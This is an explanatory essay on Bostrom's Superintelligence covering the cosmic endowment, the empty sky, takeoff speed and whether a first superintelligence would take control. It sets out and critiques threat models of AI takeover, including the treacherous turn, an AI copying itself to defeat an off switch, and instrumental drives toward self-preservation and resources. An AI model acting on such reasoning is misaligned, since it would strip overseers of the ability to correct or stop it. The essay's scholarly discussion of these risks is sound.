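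Ord sorts the possibilities by a number *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, *w* is −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If *w* rises above −1/3 permanently, acceleration ends and a probe could in principle pass any number of galaxies, although most matter may have decayed by the time it arrives. If *w* is below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

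Fading dark energy would thus tend to enlarge the endowment, unless it led to a collapse, in which case the size of the endowment would depend on when the collapse came. A crunch a trillion years from now would leave time to reach nearly every galaxy in range and use much of the starlight, but would rule out the longest waits for a colder universe. A crunch in 20 billion years would destroy most of the endowment before anyone reached it. *Forecast for the Next Eon* adds that the inhabitants of a universe may be unable to tell its fate until some critical epoch, so even a very patient singleton might have to plan without knowing it.

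### The empty sky

Bostrom's total assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilizations. The easier it is to settle the universe, the more surprising it is that nobody has reached us. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their calculation backwards and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have arrived by now from 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. Most civilizations might be neither unified nor wise, but a single one that was both would be enough to reach us.

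Perhaps we see no other civilizations because none exist. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) surveys the proposed explanations, including an argument by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that scientists know too little about the origin of life to expect other civilizations. Suppose the universe is equally likely to hold a million civilizations or only ours. The expected number is about half a million, but it should not be surprising to find no others. If ours is the only one, the whole endowment is available.

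Robin Hanson and colleagues argued in 2021 that fast-expanding civilizations exist but are still far away. If so, humanity would run into their borders long before it reached the limits set by cosmic expansion. If neighbours confined it to a tenth of the possible radius, it would have a thousandth of the volume, and the number of possible lives would fall from 10<sup>58</sup> to 10<sup>55</sup>. The fact that we see no such neighbours is only weak evidence against them. Ord shows that a civilization expanding at half light speed would already be halfway here when its first light arrived, and that one expanding at nearly light speed would arrive almost as soon as its light did.

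Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed instead that civilizations that grow too fast collapse, while those that last grow slowly or not at all. But slow growth does not explain much. Ivliev calculates that probes at 1% of light speed could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, less than 0.1% of its age. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch would use little of the energy available to a civilization with a Dyson sphere. The proposal works only if nearly every lasting civilization, and every faction within it, chooses not to expand beyond its home system.

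Ivliev argues that expansion takes few resources and makes sense once a civilization has self-maintaining, AI-run industry in space, but that it would be hard to notice because it would consist of small probes, local repairs, archives and stored genomes. He concludes that probably no old, stable civilization of this kind arose in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached us. But if successful expansion is hard to notice, our not having noticed it is poor evidence that it never happened, and nobody has searched the solar system closely enough to rule out a dormant ten-kilogram probe.

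In a later paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that powerful agents may exist elsewhere with norms of their own, and that humanity may have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. On this view, an agent should hesitate before treating everything it can reach as its endowment.

### From size to value

Bostrom ends Box 7 by representing each life's happiness as a single teardrop of joy, and says it is really important to make sure that these *are* tears of joy. Neither the arithmetic nor Figure 11, whose upper attractor is only a level of capability, can show whether those lives would be happy.

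The total of 10<sup>58</sup> lives assumes that emulated lives count. If a program that imitates a brain has no experiences, the total falls by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, to the 10<sup>43</sup> lives in space habitats. Someone who thought there was only a 1% chance that emulations matter would still get an expected total of 10<sup>56</sup>, so mild doubt changes the estimate little. Whether value adds up across lives matters more, because running the same happy century a billion times may not be a billion times as good as running it once.

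*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges the idea that the future will be either extremely good or nearly worthless. In one example, a singleton in the form of a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but would permanently make civilization 5% less valuable. If the best available future is worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. An agent that cared only about existential risk would accept it, even though the value lost would be five times the value gained.

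One defence of the either-or picture is that any decent civilization will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. The paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Bostrom's definition of wisdom allows for such a ruler, since it requires only that a singleton be patient and careful.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so a happy civilization of a hundred billion people would already be close to the best possible. In that case, most of the endowment would add almost nothing good, but suffering could still grow with every star settled. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, so even a tiny chance that someone would fill them with misery could outweigh the good they could add.

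A third defence is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other likely use, which would make all but the best futures nearly worthless by comparison. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this, but argues that it would not restore the either-or picture, because different groups might divide up space. If those with the best aims controlled 30% of the stars, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value. A singleton could prevent such a division or write one into its constitution, and its choice could matter as much as whether it reached the stars.

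## What the threshold adds to the argument about decisive strategic advantage

In chapters 5 and 6 of the 2014 book, Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might decide the future of everything within reach. He does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the takeoff is fast or medium, one project will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A superintelligence with that advantage could form a stable singleton, and probably would.
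3. A superintelligence is far above the wise-singleton sustainability threshold.
4. So once nobody opposed it, it could decide how to use the whole cosmic endowment.

The threshold greatly increases what a machine would gain from a decisive strategic advantage, though it gives no reason to think that any machine will get one. If Bostrom is right about the threshold, a machine that took over the Earth could expand well beyond it, and its intelligence at the time of the takeover would hardly matter, because even a barely superintelligent machine would have time to catch up with a far cleverer one.

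This is why Bostrom says on page 104 that takeoff speed matters for its effect on the outcome, not the date. Superintelligence arriving ten years later would make almost no difference to the endowment. But a takeoff that lasted decades instead of days could leave several powers instead of one. None of them would be unopposed, so they would have to bargain, fight or divide up space, and being above the threshold would not guarantee any of them anything.

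Bostrom ends the chapter by cautioning that what a superintelligence could do is different from what it would do. It might be able to settle the universe but not want to.

### Would one project pull ahead?

Bostrom is not quite consistent about the first premise. On page 104 he says that one project is likely to gain a decisive advantage in a fast or medium takeoff. On page 83, where he discusses a medium takeoff in more detail, he calls this only "a serious possibility".

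Much depends on the shape of the growth. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. In an illustration on page 76, recalcitrance falls as the system's capability *I* rises, and the AI adds its own effort to a constant outside effort *c*:

rate of improvement = (*c* + *I*) ÷ (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

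With outside effort alone, capability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much as the outsiders do, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover and would then become infinite, though Bostrom notes that physical limits would prevent it from becoming infinite.

Suppose two projects follow this curve, one slightly behind the other. The table compares them when the leader reaches a thousand times its crossover capability. The last column shows the same leads if both projects instead doubled in capability every six months.

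| Leader's head start | Leader's advantage on Bostrom's curve | Advantage with steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 times | 3% |
| One month | 40 times | 12% |
| Six months | 260 times | 2 times |

On Bostrom's curve, then, even a near tie can end with one project far ahead. With steady doubling it stays a near tie.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that history does not support Bostrom's curve. Bostrom bases it partly on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and assumes that the effort behind the doublings was roughly constant. Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so recalcitrance was rising. More computing power also does not mean proportionately more intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and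 oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Bostrom anticipated part of Thorstad's criticism in note 23 to chapter 4, where he grants that investment in chips had risen and suggests that software advances might make up the difference. He gives no figures for software, so the criticism still has force.

Thorstad also has more general reasons to expect growth to slow down. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so new ones get harder to find. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole would run only ten times faster. Physical limits will eventually stop some improvements. These obstacles make an explosion by several orders of magnitude less likely, but a project might need a much smaller lead than that to defeat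 its rivals. They would also matter little to a singleton, because it could take as long as it needed to overcome them.

Robin Hanson makes a different objection in a 2014 post about the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepts that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but doubts that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, each dependent on its own well-made modules, so a project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world combined. If the project kept its advances secret, others couldn't copy them, but it would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compares Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith might forge "industry" and rule the town with it.

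According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson also cites evidence that most innovation consists of many small steps. He makes an exception for computer emulations of brains. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the first one that does work could bring a sudden gain.

Bostrom has a partial answer on page 79. A follower far behind may be unable to use the leader's ideas, and an AI has no disgruntled employees who might take its secrets to a competitor. These points better explain how a project might keep a lead than how a small project would gain one. But the winner doesn't have to be small. The AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, observed that companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were already driving progress. A large company could come closer to out-innovating the world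 than Hanson's small project could, though it would also be more likely to have equals.

Bostrom expects the gap between developers to open after AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, so a near tie before this crossover would be weak evidence against the first premise. The premise depends on whether growth after the crossover looks more like Bostrom's curve or like steady doubling.

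### Would the winner take control?

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to form a singleton, and Bostrom asks on pages 88 to 90 whether a superintelligence would be as restrained. He thinks several things that hold people back might not affect an AI.

People seldom want resources without limit. Few would bet all their money on a coin toss that might double it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both gambles break even on average, so an AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would take either at slightly better odds. The cosmic endowment would make such an AI more willing to gamble, because it could win about 10<sup>20</sup> stars. People also refuse some actions on principle, or stop when things are good enough, and an AI might do neither.

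Uncertainty is another restraint on seizing power, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might foresee the results of a takeover more clearly, and it might also do much less damage. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been appalling even for the victor, but an agent with far better technology might disarm everyone without injuring anyone, or persuade whole populations to give up their weapons.

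Finally, human conspirators have to fear each other. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, of whom sixty could seize power and exclude the rest. But thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem.

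Bostrom concludes that these considerations make a takeover more likely, but he does not say by how much. His reasons apply best to a unified agent with unlimited ambitions, which developers might not build.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) doubts that even a very intelligent machine would have the power to take over. One of his arguments is that running faster only saves time, since a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can by taking ten times as long. Bostrom reasons the same way about indirect reach, but in a contest the slower machine may not have the extra time.

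In a 2015 reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, writes that AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. MIRI adds that physical experiments might slow them down. If a discovery required a new particle accelerator, they would have to wait for it to be built, which would give people more time to notice and intervene.

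Davis also suggests hiding an off switch inside the machine where the AI cannot interfere with it. Bostrom answers such proposals with the treacherous turn (pages 116 to 119), in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes only when nobody can stop it. An off switch would be little use if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. It could still help if the AI made a mistake early on, so it is unclear how much protection a switch would give.

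Goertzel agrees with Bostrom that the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it will probably take years, not decades. His doubts are about what such an AI would want. Bostrom argues that a wide range of possible minds would seek resources and protect themselves, but Goertzel points out that nobody knows whether "a wide range" means 1% of minds or 90%. Developers will also build and teach a mind rather than pick one at random, and its experience with people will influence what it becomes.

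Goertzel, who leads an open-source AI project, also thinks open development would produce many advanced AIs that had to coordinate with one another. He suggests they might eventually fuse into a single network, which would be a singleton formed by merger instead of conquest.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether superintelligence needs to be an agent. He describes a future in which many AI systems provide services, such as designing drugs or writing software, and each works on a limited task for whoever requested it. Some of these services would improve AI itself, so progress could be very fast even if no single system improved itself and had plans of its own. There might then be no machine to form a singleton.

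A company or government that controlled the best AI services could still gain a decisive advantage. But its members, being human, might fear each other as Bostrom's hundred conspirators do. Bostrom accepts in note 36 to chapter 5 that a human group in charge of an AI could have this problem, although he thinks new ways of making binding promises might solve it. If Drexler is right, Bostrom's reasons for expecting a takeover are weaker, but a human takeover remains possible.

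### Would the winner be wise?

A superintelligence that wins and takes control may still use the endowment poorly by its own standards. The threshold assumes a *wise* singleton, and a race does not select for patience or care. A project might win because it skipped the safety tests that delayed its rivals.

Bostrom does not discuss this gap, but his account of instrumental goals in chapter 7 partly fills it. He argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones: to survive, keep their final goals unchanged, think better, improve their technology and acquire resources. An AI that wants to survive for a long time has a reason to study whatever might destroy it, and one that wants to keep its goals has a reason to build probes that copy them faithfully.

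Even an AI with modest aims could expand into space to get more resources. Bostrom's example on pages 113 and 114 is a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build more computers and stronger defences, and after one successful probe, further expansion would take very few of its resources. So an AI might become wise in Bostrom's narrow sense even if the people who made it were reckless.

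This would not happen with every goal. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no use for distant galaxies, and one that discounted the future heavily might have none either. Bostrom also allows, in note 7 to chapter 8, that some AIs that learned to control their own reward signal might become inactive.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Bostrom says on page 112 that an agent with a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put a very high value on improving its own mind. As long as it has rivals, this is a reason to hurry, and an AI that redesigns itself in a hurry might damage the goals it wants to keep. It may want to preserve them without knowing how. Goertzel tends to agree that a human-level AI free to rewrite itself would probably lose its original goals eventually. The AI could slow down after winning, but by then it might have released a weapon it could not control.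 The instrumental goals therefore support Bostrom's conclusion best for an AI that has already won without damaging its goals or releasing such a weapon.

They support it less well for a human winner with obedient AI. A victorious government would be able to settle the universe but might never do so, because its members might quarrel for centuries or be content with one comfortable solar system.

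### A reason not to race

The low threshold makes winning a race to superintelligence very valuable, but it also means that humanity has less need for anyone to win. If present-day humanity is already above the threshold, the competitors could settle the universe without superintelligence by working together and taking enough care, since Bostrom says on page 103 that humanity lacks only unity and wisdom. Winning quickly would bring the benefits sooner and let the winner choose how to use the endowment. The trade-off in *Astronomical Waste* implies that the time saved is worth little to someone concerned mainly with the very long term.

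A developer might accept all this and still race, for fear that somebody worse would win. That fear is a reason to seek an agreement, because nobody would need to hurry if everyone could verify that the others had slowed down.

Bostrom's examples show how hard it is to reach such agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. The great powers would also have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters in the United Nations. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union. Forty years later Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with Mikhail Gorbachev, who did not believe him because the Americans were not even sharing their milking machines.

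AI might be harder to control than nuclear weapons. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* predicted that states would publicly call for a ban while funding secret projects, which would need only some computers and a few researchers in a basement. Secret projects are less of a worry while training a leading model takes large data centres, because projects that need a lot of physical capital are easier to monitor (Bostrom, p. 84). More efficient methods could make them a serious worry again.

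People who reject much of Bostrom's argument disagree about whether to restrict AI research. Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates what a superintelligence could do, but he does not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. Goertzel thinks that stopping all dangerous technologies would require a global police state and would probably fail anyway. He prefers an "AGI Nanny", a moderately advanced AI that would protect humanity from dangerous technology while more capable systems emerged gradually. He also quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who calls a plan to restrict advanced AI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control those few.

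Bostrom's example of the hundred conspirators also raises a problem for coordination. If sixty people can't trust each other after seizing power, eight billion may not keep an agreement for thousands of years. A single AI would avoid this difficulty, which is perhaps the best argument that humanity needs superintelligence to reach the endowment at all. But the first agreement could be much shorter. A few governments and companies could agree to slow down for some decades and use the time to improve how they monitor each other and make joint decisions. They would not yet be a singleton, and their agreement might collapse, but while it lasted they would be working on the unity and wisdom that Bostrom says humanity lacks.
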